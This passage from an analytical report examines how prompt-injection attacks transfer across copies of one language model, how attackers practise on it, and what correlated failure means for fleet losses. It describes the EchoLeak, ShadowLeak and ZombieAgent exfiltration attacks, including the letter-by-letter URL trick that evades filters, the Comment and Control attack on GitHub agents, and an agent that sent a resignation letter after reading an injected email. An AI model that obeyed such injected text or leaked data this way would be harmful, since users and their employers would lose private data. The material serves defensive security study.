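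Anthropic leaves out of this comparison any model that participants attacked directly in those rounds, because such models typically do worse on the benchmark, where many of the attacks were tailored to them. This supports the moderate form of the premise, since directly attacked models are at a disadvantage even against attacks that Gray Swan selected for transferring well.

Results for repeated attempts also indicate how failures cluster. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success *q*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. When some scenarios are easy to attack and others very hard, the actual chance is lower, because extra attempts on the hard scenarios rarely succeed.

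| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Repeated attempts if all had the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% after 15 | about 9% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, which The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported. The GPT-5.6 Sol figures are from July 2026, and Schneier (2026) quoted them in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The Fable 5 figures are from Anthropic's September comparison.

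In every row, repeated attempts succeeded less often than they would have if each attempt had the same chance of success. After 100 attempts on Opus 4.5, attackers had still failed 37% of the time, compared with about 1% if the chance had been equal. The same weights can therefore be easy to hijack in one setting and very hard to hijack in another. We can't tell from these numbers how well one particular text would work in different settings, because the attempts in a scenario may use different texts.

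Anthropic's test of web-browsing agents shows the clustering more directly. It used attacks originally aimed at Claude Opus 4.7, with ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 (2.6%) succeeded. If every attempt had had the same 2.6% chance, about 26 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 10 did. Once an attack had worked in a scenario, another attempt there had at least a 21% chance of success, however the 29 successes were divided among the 10 scenarios. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attempt succeeded.

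Part of this variation arises because copies of Fable 5.1 do not always run on the same weights. When filters detect material that might help with hacking or biological weapons, Anthropic passes the request to an older model. In the browsing test, older models handled about 16% of attempts but accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. The effect was larger in coding tasks, where Gray Swan used an improved version of Shade optimised on the same 40 scenarios. Shade succeeded in 57% of attempts on Fable 5.1 overall. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but roughly nine in ten succeeded when the request passed to Opus 4.8, the older model that handled the rest.

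Two assistants bought under one model name can therefore use different weights to answer the same email, if the surrounding text triggers a filter in one but not the other. This makes copies less alike than assumed, though here the variation mostly helped the attacker.

In the same coding test, the improved Shade succeeded in 91% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 with thinking on, and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. The repeat rate can't be lower than the average success rate, so a successful attack from that set would have worked again in the same scenario at least 91% of the time. Anthropic considers the test much easier for the attacker than real conditions, because Shade had trained on the same scenarios it was tested on. An attacker who could reproduce the victim's setting that closely would have good reason to expect an attack that worked on one copy to work on nearly all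 the others.

### Three vendors on GitHub

In April 2026, a single attack appeared to work unchanged on different companies' AI agents. GitHub is a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Many projects there use AI agents that start automatically when someone proposes a change (a pull request) or reports a problem (an issue). Outsiders can write both. The security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, found that he could use this text to hijack such agents and make them reveal passwords and access keys. He called the attack Comment and Control.

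SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* listed the affected products as Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Some retellings went further, including *Comment and Control*, in which Vaughan (2026) wrote that one pull request title hijacked all three at once.

In his own account, which ThreatCluster reposted, Guan makes a smaller claim. He discovered the pattern in the Claude product, then worked with Liu and Zhong to validate "the same attack class" against the others. The entry points also differed. SecurityV0 (2026) listed pull request titles, the text of issues, comments, and hidden comments inside them. The case is therefore evidence that one method, with some adaptation, worked on agents from three vendors, but not that the same text worked on all three. We also can't calculate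 a transfer rate from it without knowing how many other agents or wordings the three researchers tried without success.

Both the models and the software around them contributed. The models followed instructions from strangers, and the software put the strangers' text into the same prompt as the task and gave the agent access to the project's secrets and to tools that could publish them. The vendors treated the problem as a fault in their products. Anthropic said its tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It blocked one system command that the agent had been able to run and revised the documentation, but these measures did not change the model.

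The three products shared a weakness in their models and a mistake in their design, and the design mistake alone would have been enough to make them fail in the same way. The outcome could have looked the same if all three vendors had used one model, so the case is a poor guide to how much damage comes from sharing weights.

### How strongly copies fail together

One number can summarise how closely two copies' failures go together. Let *b* be the chance that an attack picked at random works on a copy, and *r* the chance that it works on a second copy when it has worked on the first. If both copies have the same average success rate, the correlation between their outcomes is

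ρ = (r − b) / (1 − b).

ρ is 0 if an attack's success on one copy doesn't change its chance of success on the other, and 1 if every attack either works on both copies or fails on both. For the phishing emails in San Diego, where *b* was 13% and *r* about 18%, ρ was about 0.06. For reruns on Opus 4.5 in the Arena, where *b* was 0.5% and *r* at least 50%, ρ was about 0.5 or more.

The gap is large, but two features of the comparison exaggerate it. The Arena's *b* includes thousands of failed drafts, while every phishing lure was a finished message that an expert had prepared. The Arena reruns also used the same conversation, which is like sending the same email to the same employee again. An attack should work less often on a copy with different instructions and mail.

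With those reservations, premise 2 should read:

*Copies of one model fail with strong but incomplete correlation. An attack that has worked once has roughly an even chance or better of working again in the same conversation. In a different deployment of the same model its chance is probably lower, by an amount that depends on how much the deployments differ.*

To find that amount, researchers could take about 100 attacks that had each worked in an imitation inbox and run them, unchanged, on 50 realistic deployments of the same model. The deployments would differ in their standing instructions, tools, user requests and surrounding mail. The researchers would run each attack perhaps 20 times on each deployment, to tell an attack that always works on some deployments from one that sometimes works on all of them. They would count the harmful action separately from its concealment. The experiment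 would take about 100,000 runs, well under half the number of attempts in the Arena.

The most useful result would be the share of the 50 deployments that a typical attack hijacked, and how much that share varied between attacks. Copies would be no worse than the San Diego employees in this respect if the share averaged 20%, while an average of 80% would make the premise nearly right as originally stated.

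## Practising on the same model, and repairing every copy at once

A thousand copies with the same weakness are in danger once somebody finds a text that exploits it. The third premise is that an attacker can find such a text by practising on the same model, unseen by the intended victims. This largely holds for weaknesses in the model itself, but less so for those in the instructions and tools around it. The developer can practise too, and can then repair every copy at once.

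### Rehearsal without witnesses

The caller who deceived American restaurants for ten years could practise only on real people. A manager who saw through his story could remember it, warn colleagues or call the actual police. He could not erase a suspicious manager's memory of the call and try a different opening.

An attacker can practise on the same language model they plan to attack. Answering a request doesn't change the model's weights, so each new conversation starts from the same state as the last unless the harness saves notes between them. The attacker can change one sentence of an email and repeat the test enough times to tell whether the change helped or the result was due to random sampling.

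MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, lists the practice in ATLAS, its catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. In the entry *Verify Attack*, an adversary tests an attack through the model's online interface or on an offline copy, and later uses it "against many edge devices running copies of the target model". Edge devices are machines, such as phones and cameras, that run a model themselves. MITRE says the tests may be hard to detect because they can need very few queries or be run offline. The entry gives no evidence of how often criminals use the technique.

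When an attacker rents a model, every practice run passes through the developer's computers. If anyone can download the weights, as with gpt-oss-20b, the attacker can practise in complete privacy, and the model stays the same until the attacker replaces it.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much an attacker gains from remembering earlier attempts when the defender forgets them. They wrote the 21 scenarios for Lambda's competition between AI agents. In each, an attacking model tries to make a defending model break a rule, such as never putting a certain code in a draft reply. The attacker has up to 15 attempts and sees its earlier attempts and the replies to them, while the defender starts afresh each time. In a comparison on three scenarios, attackers with this record won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers without it won none, given the same number of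 attempts.

Giving the defender a memory made attacks less successful. Attackers won 31 of 54 contests against a defender that forgot each attempt, but only 17 of 54 against one that remembered. In the second case, the attackers' instructions were still written for a defender that forgot, which might have handicapped them. But when Jain and colleagues corrected the instructions, the attackers did even worse, winning 8 of 54. These experiments are small, and each covers only three scenarios. The results fit ordinary experience, though, since an employee who has just refused one strange request is likely to be suspicious of the next.

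### The arithmetic of practice

Suppose every practice attempt has the same independent chance *q* of success. To have a probability *P* of at least one success, the attacker needs

k = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − q)

attempts. If *q* is 0.5%, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the Arena, 139 attempts give an even chance of a success and 598 give a 95% chance. If the resulting attack then works half the time, as Arena attacks roughly did when repeated, it will take over about 500 of 1,000 similar copies. An attacker who sent an untested message to 1,000 employees, each with a fixed 0.5% chance of falling for it, would catch about 5.

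The hundredfold difference comes entirely from practice. An untested draft sent to 1,000 copies of the model would also work on about 5 on average. The calculation shows how much practice helps an attacker, but it doesn't show that models are a hundred times easier to exploit than people.

The employee rate is also far too low. At the click rates from San Diego, about 130 of 1,000 employees would click on an average lure and 310 on the best one. If 73% of those clicks led to a dangerous step, as in the ETH Zurich study, roughly 95 to 225 people would take that step. An attacker can get these results without practising on the target, because some pretexts work well in many workplaces.

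The figure of 500 hijacked copies is also uncertain, because the Arena rerun rate applies only to reruns of the same conversation. If the attack worked on only 20% of real deployments, it would hijack about 200, which is within the range for employees.

Jain and colleagues found a somewhat higher rerun rate. They replayed the messages from 62 successful contests three times against each of three models. The messages succeeded again in 67% of trials on the model where they had first worked and in 12% of trials on the other two, so practising on the right model made a large difference. A single email would probably succeed less than 67% of the time, because each trial replayed the whole series of messages that led up to the original success, stopping as soon as one worked.

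The attacker can also improve these odds by testing an attack several times before sending it. Suppose half of the attacks that have worked once work 90% of the time and the other half work 10% of the time, for an average of 50%. The attacker runs each one five more times and keeps those that succeed at least four times. About 92% of the reliable attacks pass this test, compared with fewer than one in 2,000 of the unreliable ones. An attack that passes would therefore take over about 900 of 1,000 copies in the same circumstances. The extra runs would not help if every attack worked exactly half the time.

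A more robust model slows practice but doesn't prevent it. At the 0.1% success rate against Claude Fable 5.1, the attacker would need 693 attempts for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once and 2,995 for a 95% chance. Software can make that many attempts with little human work.

### What persistent attackers achieve

The calculation also wrongly assumes that attempts are independent. Attackers learn from failures, so later attempts should do better than earlier ones. But some targets are much harder than others, and hundreds of attempts on a hard one may all fail. Studies of adaptive attackers, who change their attack based on how a defence responds, show both effects.

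Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some defences give the model extra instructions, some train it on examples of attacks, some add a separate filter, and two rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked each defence with methods that propose a text, score the result and revise. In some tests a language model rewrote the most promising texts over many generations, and in others the researchers trained a model to attack. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

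These percentages are the share of tasks for which the attacker eventually found something that worked, not the share of copies that one finished attack would hijack. They show how much an attacker gains from practice, because Nasr and colleagues compared a fixed attack text with the automated search, which could make up to 800 attempts at each task in a benchmark of office tasks.

| Model, with no outside defence | Tasks hijacked by the fixed text | Tasks hijacked after a search | Median attempts before the first success |
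|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama that its developers trained to ignore injections. The medians leave out tasks that the search never broke. Adding defences slowed the search, but even in the slowest case, GPT-5 Mini with one of the hidden checks, the median was 110 attempts. So 139 attempts was a realistic budget for these models, and often more than the search needed.

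The search also usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts, so an attacker who had failed by then gained little by continuing in the same way. Nasr and colleagues expect that starting again from scratch would help. Human participants and the search both attacked the same 29 scenarios. The participants, who did not know that a defence might be in place, collectively broke all 29, while the search broke 69%.

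The conditions were easier than those a criminal would face. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool use, and the automated search against the filters received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues also gave the attacker plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all. Access to a model's weights lets an attacker calculate how a small change in the text would shift the model's output, but the researchers found methods based on such calculations unreliable and generally recommend working with the text directly.

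Deep, Emmons and colleagues (April 2026) tested much longer attacks in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets in the standing instructions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and an attacking model tried to extract them in conversation, making ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds. The nine configurations were no defence, six single defences, all six combined, and the combination without its output filter. The output filter is ordinary program code that blocks any reply containing text from the standing instructions.

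The unprotected chatbot gave up everything within 25 rounds. The five single defences other than the output filter lasted between 39 and 277 rounds, or about 390 to 2,770 attempts. In each case, the attack made almost no progress for a long time, then revealed nearly everything in a single round. A company that had stopped testing after 250 attempts would have considered most of these defences fairly strong.

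The output filter leaked nothing in 500 rounds, alone or in combination, or in six further runs of 5,000 attempts each. (The paper gives the total for these runs as 15,000 rather than 30,000.) This result is less impressive than it looks, because the filter and the scoring program both checked only for the secret word for word. A reply that spelled it out letter by letter would have got past the filter without counting as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They tested only attacks by the chatbot's own user, not hidden instructions in an email. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing.

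They also conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, but their own data include a partial exception. The combination of defences without the output filter leaked in 23 of 5,000 attempts, with a worst score of 0.10. Leaking a single secret would have scored 0.30, so the leaks contained only the chatbot's name or fragments of its instructions. Together, several imperfect defences kept all three secrets, although the scoring could detect only word-for-word leaks.

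The main experiment by Jain and colleagues, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, covers newer models but allows much less practice. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked and defended in all 21 scenarios, for 945 contests in total. On the first attempt, attackers' success rates were 0% against Opus, 0% against GPT and 1% against Gemini. Within 15 attempts, the rates had reached 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and were still rising. The defenders had no working tools, so success meant only that a reply contained something forbidden. Even so, a security test that gave each attacker one attempt would have found almost none of these weaknesses.

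### What the attacker cannot rehearse

Practising on a model is easier than practising on a particular company's assistant. An attacker can rent the same weights, but usually doesn't know the assistant's standing instructions, its tools or the other mail in the inbox. These details can greatly affect whether an attack works. In Lambda's competition, 20 teams built defences around the same open model, gpt-oss-20b, and the success rate of attacks varied by 26.5 percentage points across the defences.

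Jain and colleagues added one paragraph of instructions telling the defending models to distrust later additions that contradicted the main document. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 of 270 to 70 of 270. In two scenarios where the attacker pretended to have special authority, they fell from 23 of 90 to none, but in a scenario about protecting a previous user's password, they didn't fall. The attackers could adapt to the new paragraph during these contests. Someone practising on an imitation assistant that lacked the paragraph would have no reason to adapt, so their attack might fail against the real one.

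Secrecy alone is fairly weak protection if the attacker can test the real system. MELON, one of the hidden checks that Nasr and colleagues attacked, runs the model a second time with a dummy request. If the model makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from an injection. The automated search beat this check 76% of the time when the attacking model had no description of it, and 95% of the time when the researchers supplied one. In both cases, the search had access to the protected system's responses. An attacker who practises only on an imitation lacks that information and should do worse than 76%.

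Standing instructions may also leak. In tests by Deep and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all three secrets within about 100 attempts, with their default safety settings and no added defence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about 3,000 attempts to reach its worst leak, but each model was attacking a copy of itself, so this may be partly because Claude was a less effective attacker. An outsider could probe the email assistants in a similar way if they answer strangers, but the probes would go through the target company's mail system, where someone might notice them.

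Attackers can practise more easily on products that anyone can subscribe to, because they can buy the instructions and tools along with the model. Practising can still take a lot of work. The security company Aim found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs, by sending its user an email. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Aim's researchers needed about three months to work out how Copilot operated. The 139 attempts in the calculation don't include this kind of preparation.

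Updates shorten the time an attack keeps working. Developers can change a rented model or its default settings without telling customers, and Jain and colleagues list this among the reasons others may be unable to reproduce their results. Attackers have the same problem, because an email that worked on Monday may fail on Friday. The simplest precaution is to test the attack again just before sending it. Downloaded weights don't change like this, so an attack on a company that runs its own model may work until the company replaces the model.

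Developers can also watch for people practising attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says the company looks for attacks across its services, imitates the methods it finds and uses them to improve its defences. It doesn't say how often this catches anyone. A few hundred requests, spread over several accounts and disguised as ordinary testing, would be a tiny part of a large developer's traffic. Security researchers and businesses testing their own products also send prompt injections, so even an obvious attack doesn't prove that its sender is a criminal.

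An attacker can therefore practise unseen on the model and on any product that is open to the public. A private deployment is harder to practise on because the attacker has to imitate it, and may not learn whether the imitation was good enough until the real attack.

### Developers can practise too

A model is convenient to test for the same reasons it is convenient to attack. A developer can reset it and run thousands of attempts, with better access than an outsider has. OpenAI did this for the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser where the agent can click and type for the user. The company trained a language model to write injections and let it try each one on the Atlas agent in a simulator. After every trial, the attacking model received a full record of what the agent had done, including reasoning that OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders.

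One attack it found was an email that told the agent to resign on the user's behalf. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the model against the attacks it had found, and in December 2025 reported that all Atlas users had received it. The company gave no success rates from before and after the training, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It also said prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

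A change to a model's weights applies to every copy that runs on them, including copies that start work the next day. Customers of a hosted model get the improvement without having to learn anything. By contrast, staff training barely helped in San Diego, and an employer has to repeat it for every new recruit.

The developer has a harder task than the attacker, however, because the attacker needs only one weakness that the tests missed. Different attackers also find different weaknesses. When Jain and colleagues pooled the results from their three attacking models, they had 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker found, though the pooled results came from three times as many contests. A developer that tests only with its own model will probably miss some weaknesses that a rival's model would find.

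Training on known attacks can also give false confidence. MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks, but Nasr and colleagues raised it to 96% by searching for new ones. They note that in earlier work on image recognition, training gave real robustness only when developers kept searching for new attacks during training. OpenAI's method is closer to this, since the company keeps training new versions against its best automated attacker.

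Computer scientists defended uniform systems on related grounds long before language models. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) argued that the conventional view of software monocultures as exceptionally vulnerable is oversimplified. Based on how attackers react to a defence, they concluded that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a very sensible choice.

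The discussion at the Air Force workshop that Schneider had reported on the year before shows why these reactions matter. Attackers have little reason to use subtle methods while easy ones work, and the participants believed that the easy ones mostly exploited administrators' mistakes. Once a uniform configuration has removed those mistakes, attackers turn to errors in the software itself, and automated diversity is meant to counter these attacks. Schneier partly agreed in 2010, writing that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two run by less expert administrators.

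The workshop also identified a way variety can help the attacker. Computers on an internal network often trust one another, so an attacker who breaks into any of them can use it to reach the rest. If the computers are all different, the attacker can choose the one easiest to break into. The same could happen to the 1,000 email assistants if they trusted files in a shared folder. An attacker could hijack an assistant running on the weakest model, then use the folder to reach assistants running on stronger ones.

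This defence of uniformity doesn't depend on central repair, because the workshop considered only security risks and set aside the benefits of maintaining and patching identical machines. Fast repair is an additional argument, and its strength depends on how fast the repairs are.

### Five months to repair Copilot

EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim found and named in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a well-documented example of a weakness that was repaired centrally. The attacker sent an ordinary-looking email with hidden instructions. When Copilot later read the user's mail, it followed them, collected private information from the user's files and passed it to the attacker. The user didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

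Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried to fix it in April, then found further problems in May, and the two companies disclosed it on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and said it had affected no customers. It repaired the flaw on its own servers, so the fix reached every Copilot user at once, and SecurityWeek reported that customers didn't need to do anything. But the repair took about five months. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that this was very long for such a flaw. He explained that the problem was new, and it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them.

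OpenAI was quicker to fix two flaws that the security company Radware had found in ChatGPT. Hidden instructions in an email could make ChatGPT's research agent leak data from the user's Gmail account. According to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025), OpenAI learned of this flaw on 18 June 2025 and fixed it in early August, about seven weeks later. A similar attack called ZombieAgent could take data from services connected to ChatGPT. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reported that OpenAI learned of the flaw behind it in September 2025 and fixed it in mid-December.

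An attack is much faster than a repair that takes weeks. Once the attacker has a working email, a mail server can deliver it to 1,000 inboxes within minutes, and assistants that process mail automatically may act on it before anyone has read it. The repair comes too late for those victims. It protects only users the attacker hasn't reached yet and anyone who would have been exposed to later attacks.

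The delay matters less if the developer or a friendly researcher finds the flaw first, as happened in all three of these cases. The remaining danger is that a criminal finds it independently during the repair. If criminals discover a given flaw once a year on average, at random times, the chance that they do so during a five-month repair is 1 − e^(−5/12), or about 34%, compared with about 13% during a seven-week repair. The true discovery rate is unknown and will rise if automated attackers get better, but these figures show why a repair is worth shortening even when nobody appears to be exploiting the flaw.

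If a criminal finds the flaw first, the repair can't start until somebody notices the attack. Employees can report a suspicious message within minutes, but a hijacked assistant may finish its work without reporting what it did. A developer can see requests from thousands of companies, so if it recognises the malicious email in one inbox, it can block the same text everywhere, long before it has a proper repair. This works only until the attacker rewrites the email, and only for models that the developer hosts. Companies that run downloaded weights have to install any repair themselves.

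### Narrow repairs and general ones

A fast repair has limited use if the attacker can get around it with a small change. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, noted that EchoLeak was a variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. In each product, an injection made the model collect private data and put it into a web address on the attacker's server.

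OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses, but the ZombieAgent attack got around this narrow repair. According to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*, the attack supplied a set of ready-made addresses, one for each letter or digit, and had ChatGPT spell out the data by opening them in order. ChatGPT never had to change an address, so the protection didn't apply. The same method would defeat an output filter that looks only for a complete secret in a single reply.

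A repair works against more attacks if it prevents the harmful result regardless of which text caused it. Willison describes the dangerous combination as access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these stops this kind of data theft, however the email is worded, though a hijacked assistant could still delete files or mislead its user.

Gruss proposed a deeper change, in which agents would keep trusted instructions clearly separate from untrusted data. Some designs already do part of this by having the agent choose its actions before it reads any outside material. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their automated attacks because, in most of the chosen scenarios, an injection would arrive too late to change the plan and would be certain to fail.

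General repairs tend to make agents less useful, and a central repair does this to every copy. On the office benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of ordinary tasks with no outside defence but 39% with the Protect AI filter. Even with the filter, the search still hijacked 90% of the tasks it attacked. Designs that set the agent's plan in advance give much better protection, but they suit only some tasks. An assistant with such a design can summarise the morning's mail, but if the user asks it to do whatever a colleague's email requests, it can't plan its actions until it has read the email.

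## What shared failure does to losses, spread and incentives

Until the weakness is repaired, the damage depends on how many assistants one attack takes over. Suppose attack campaigns hijack an average of 10 of a company's 1,000 email assistants. One company might lose about 10 in every campaign, while another loses none in 99 campaigns and all 1,000 in the hundredth. Both have the same average loss, but the assistants' failures are more strongly correlated at the second company.

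### Three fleets with the same average

Suppose a campaign has the same chance *p* of hijacking each assistant. The correlation ρ between two assistants' failures, which came to about 0.06 for the San Diego phishing emails and about 0.5 for attacks rerun on Claude Opus 4.5, doesn't change the expected number of hijacked assistants. That is always 1,000*p*. It does change the variance of that number, which is

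1,000 · p(1 − p) · (1 + 999ρ)

if every pair of assistants has the same correlation. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results stray from their average.

Three fleets of 1,000 assistants each have 10 expected compromises per campaign. In the independent fleet, each assistant has its own 1% chance of failing. In the all-or-nothing fleet, a campaign has a 1% chance of hijacking every assistant and otherwise hijacks none. In the partial-shock fleet, a campaign has a 2% chance of containing an attack that can work on the shared model, and each assistant then has a 50% chance of following it.

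| Fleet | Correlation ρ | Standard deviation | Chance of at least one compromise | Chance of 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | about 3 | 99.996% | practically 0 |
| Partial-shock | about 0.5 | about 70 | 2% | 2% |
| All-or-nothing | 1 | about 99 | 1% | 1% |

The partial-shock fleet is the closest of the three to the Opus 4.5 reruns, although the correlation between real deployments is probably lower.

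Even a low correlation matters in a large fleet, because the formula multiplies it by 999. If ρ were only 0.06, the standard deviation would be about 25, eight times the independent fleet's. A large human workforce with San Diego's correlation would therefore also have some very bad days.

Correlation makes a collapse more likely, but it also makes a campaign less likely to breach any assistant at all. If a fleet loses hundreds of assistants at a time and still averages 10 losses per campaign, it must lose none in most campaigns. Over 100 campaigns, the independent fleet would almost certainly have a breach every time, while the all-or-nothing fleet would, on average, lose every assistant in one campaign and none in the other 99.

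### Which losses correlation makes worse

Suppose all 1,000 assistants can open the same confidential plan for a merger. Once one has leaked it, further leaks do little extra harm. The independent fleet is almost certain to leak the plan in any campaign, while the all-or-nothing fleet has a 1% chance of leaking it. Shared passwords, signing keys and customer databases are much the same, so for these a company would prefer its assistants to fail together.

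The preference reverses if the company can cope with a few failures but not hundreds. If its technicians can restore 50 assistants in a day, the independent fleet will practically never exceed that limit. The all-or-nothing fleet will exceed it by 950 in one campaign out of 100, and the partial-shock fleet by about 450 in one out of 50. If harm grows with the square of the number hijacked, the expected harm is about 110 units for the independent fleet, 5,005 for the partial-shock fleet and 10,000 for the all-or-nothing fleet.

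There is a general rule behind these examples. Let h(n) be the harm from *n* compromises. If each further compromise adds at least as much harm as the one before, the curve of h lies on or below the straight line joining its two ends:

h(n) ≤ (1 − n/1,000) · h(0) + (n/1,000) · h(1,000).

Averaging both sides over campaigns, with 10 compromises expected, gives an expected harm of at most 0.99·h(0) + 0.01·h(1,000). The all-or-nothing fleet has exactly this expected harm, so no fleet with the same average number of compromises does worse. If each further compromise adds less harm than the one before, the inequality reverses and no fleet with that average does better than the all-or-nothing fleet. The extreme case is a single ruinous breach, where the first compromise does all the harm.

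Some losses lie in between and grow in proportion to the number of hijacked inboxes. If a fraudster steals $200 through each one, the expected loss is $2,000 in all three fleets. Correlation then affects only how predictable the loss is, unless a bad campaign could cost more than the company can pay.

Losses in payment systems probably grow faster than the number of failures, because when only one bank fails, its customers can often be paid through others. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) cites research by Eisenbach and colleagues which found that an attack on the five most active banks in the American wholesale payment system would affect about a third of the network by value. Nagaraj and Lee work for the Federal Reserve, but their monograph is preliminary and gives only their personal views.

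Harm can accelerate in financial markets for another reason. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents in these markets, points out that agents with correlated errors change the conditions they all respond to next, so their errors can compound over time. One mistaken trading agent among a thousand would hardly move an asset's price, but if many wrongly sell it, the falling price may lead them to sell more.

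### An attacker doesn't pick at random

The low chance of a first breach in the correlated fleets depends on campaigns arriving at random, which is no longer the case when an attacker can practise.

In this example, there are 100 possible attacks. In the all-or-nothing fleet, only one works, and it works on every assistant. In the independent fleet, each assistant falls for one attack, which is chosen at random for each assistant separately. An attack picked at random works on an average of 10 assistants in either fleet.

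If the attacker rents the model, tries all 100 attacks in private and sends the one that works, they breach all 1,000 assistants in the all-or-nothing fleet, and the chance of a breach rises from 1% to 100%. In the partial-shock fleet, where two attacks would each work on half the assistants, the attacker breaches about 500. In the independent fleet, even the best of the 100 attacks would breach only about 19, and the attacker would have trouble identifying it because practising on one assistant reveals nothing about the others.

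The rarity of a first breach therefore protects against accidents and careless attackers, but not against someone who practises. Neither fleet is safe for a company that would be ruined by the leak of a single secret, since almost any campaign will extract it from the independent fleet and any attacker who prepares will extract it from the correlated one.

An attacker could also send all 100 attacks to everyone. Each assistant in the independent fleet would then receive the one that works on it, so that fleet would lose all 1,000 too. Variety protects this fleet only if sending many different attacks is costly or attracts attention. It would probably attract some attention, since the company would receive 100,000 malicious emails, 99,000 of which would fail.

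### The loss that more copies don't dilute

Banks and insurers usually protect themselves by holding many small risks. One house fire is unpredictable, but the number of fires among a million houses is fairly steady. Nagaraj and Lee prove that a fleet of agents with a shared weakness doesn't gain this protection as it grows.

Their measure of risk is expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. They write the harm from agent *k* as

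Lₖ = aₖ · M · B + ξₖ.

B is 1 if a common shock occurs, which has probability *s*, and 0 otherwise. M is the size of the shock, aₖ is how exposed the agent is to it, with an average of 1, and ξₖ is the agent's own independent misfortune, with an average of μ. As the fleet grows, the individual misfortunes average out to μ and the shock remains. If α is the share of cases counted as the worst, and *s* is no greater than α, the expected shortfall of the average loss per agent approaches

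M · s/α + μ.

For example, suppose each campaign has a 1% chance of a shock that makes every agent lose one unit, and there are no other losses. Among 1,000 campaigns, the worst 5% are the roughly 10 that contain the shock and about 40 with no loss. The average loss per agent is 0.20 over those 50 campaigns, compared with 0.01 over all 1,000. The 0.20 average is the same whether the fleet has a thousand agents or a million.

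If each agent instead failed independently 1% of the time, the expected shortfall would be about 0.017 for 1,000 agents and 0.0102 for a million. It would keep falling towards the mean of 0.01 as more agents were added.

Expected shortfall can still be the same for a partial failure and a total one. At the 5% level, the partial-shock fleet also has an expected shortfall of 0.20, because the worst 5% of campaigns contain all of its losses. The two fleets' results differ only when the measure covers a narrower tail, such as the worst 1% of campaigns, where the all-or-nothing fleet loses everything and the partial-shock fleet loses about 51%.

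The mathematics comes from older work on bank loans, as Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge. A bank can't escape a recession by lending to more people, because the recession affects all of them. The theorem is sound, but it assumes a common shock and does not specify how likely that shock is. In their numerical example the chance is 3%, which gives an expected shortfall of 0.75 against a mean loss of 0.18. They call these parameters illustrative and say that how to estimate the real values is largely unsolved, since a fleet may have had only one fleet-wide failure, or none.

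A related theorem concerns irreversible harm, such as the deletion of a company's only copy of its records. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that detection can't lower the minimum loss from such harm. The only ways to lower it are to take away the agents' power to do the harm or to reduce the share of agents exposed to the shock. They suggest installing model updates in stages, so that a bad update reaches only part of the fleet.

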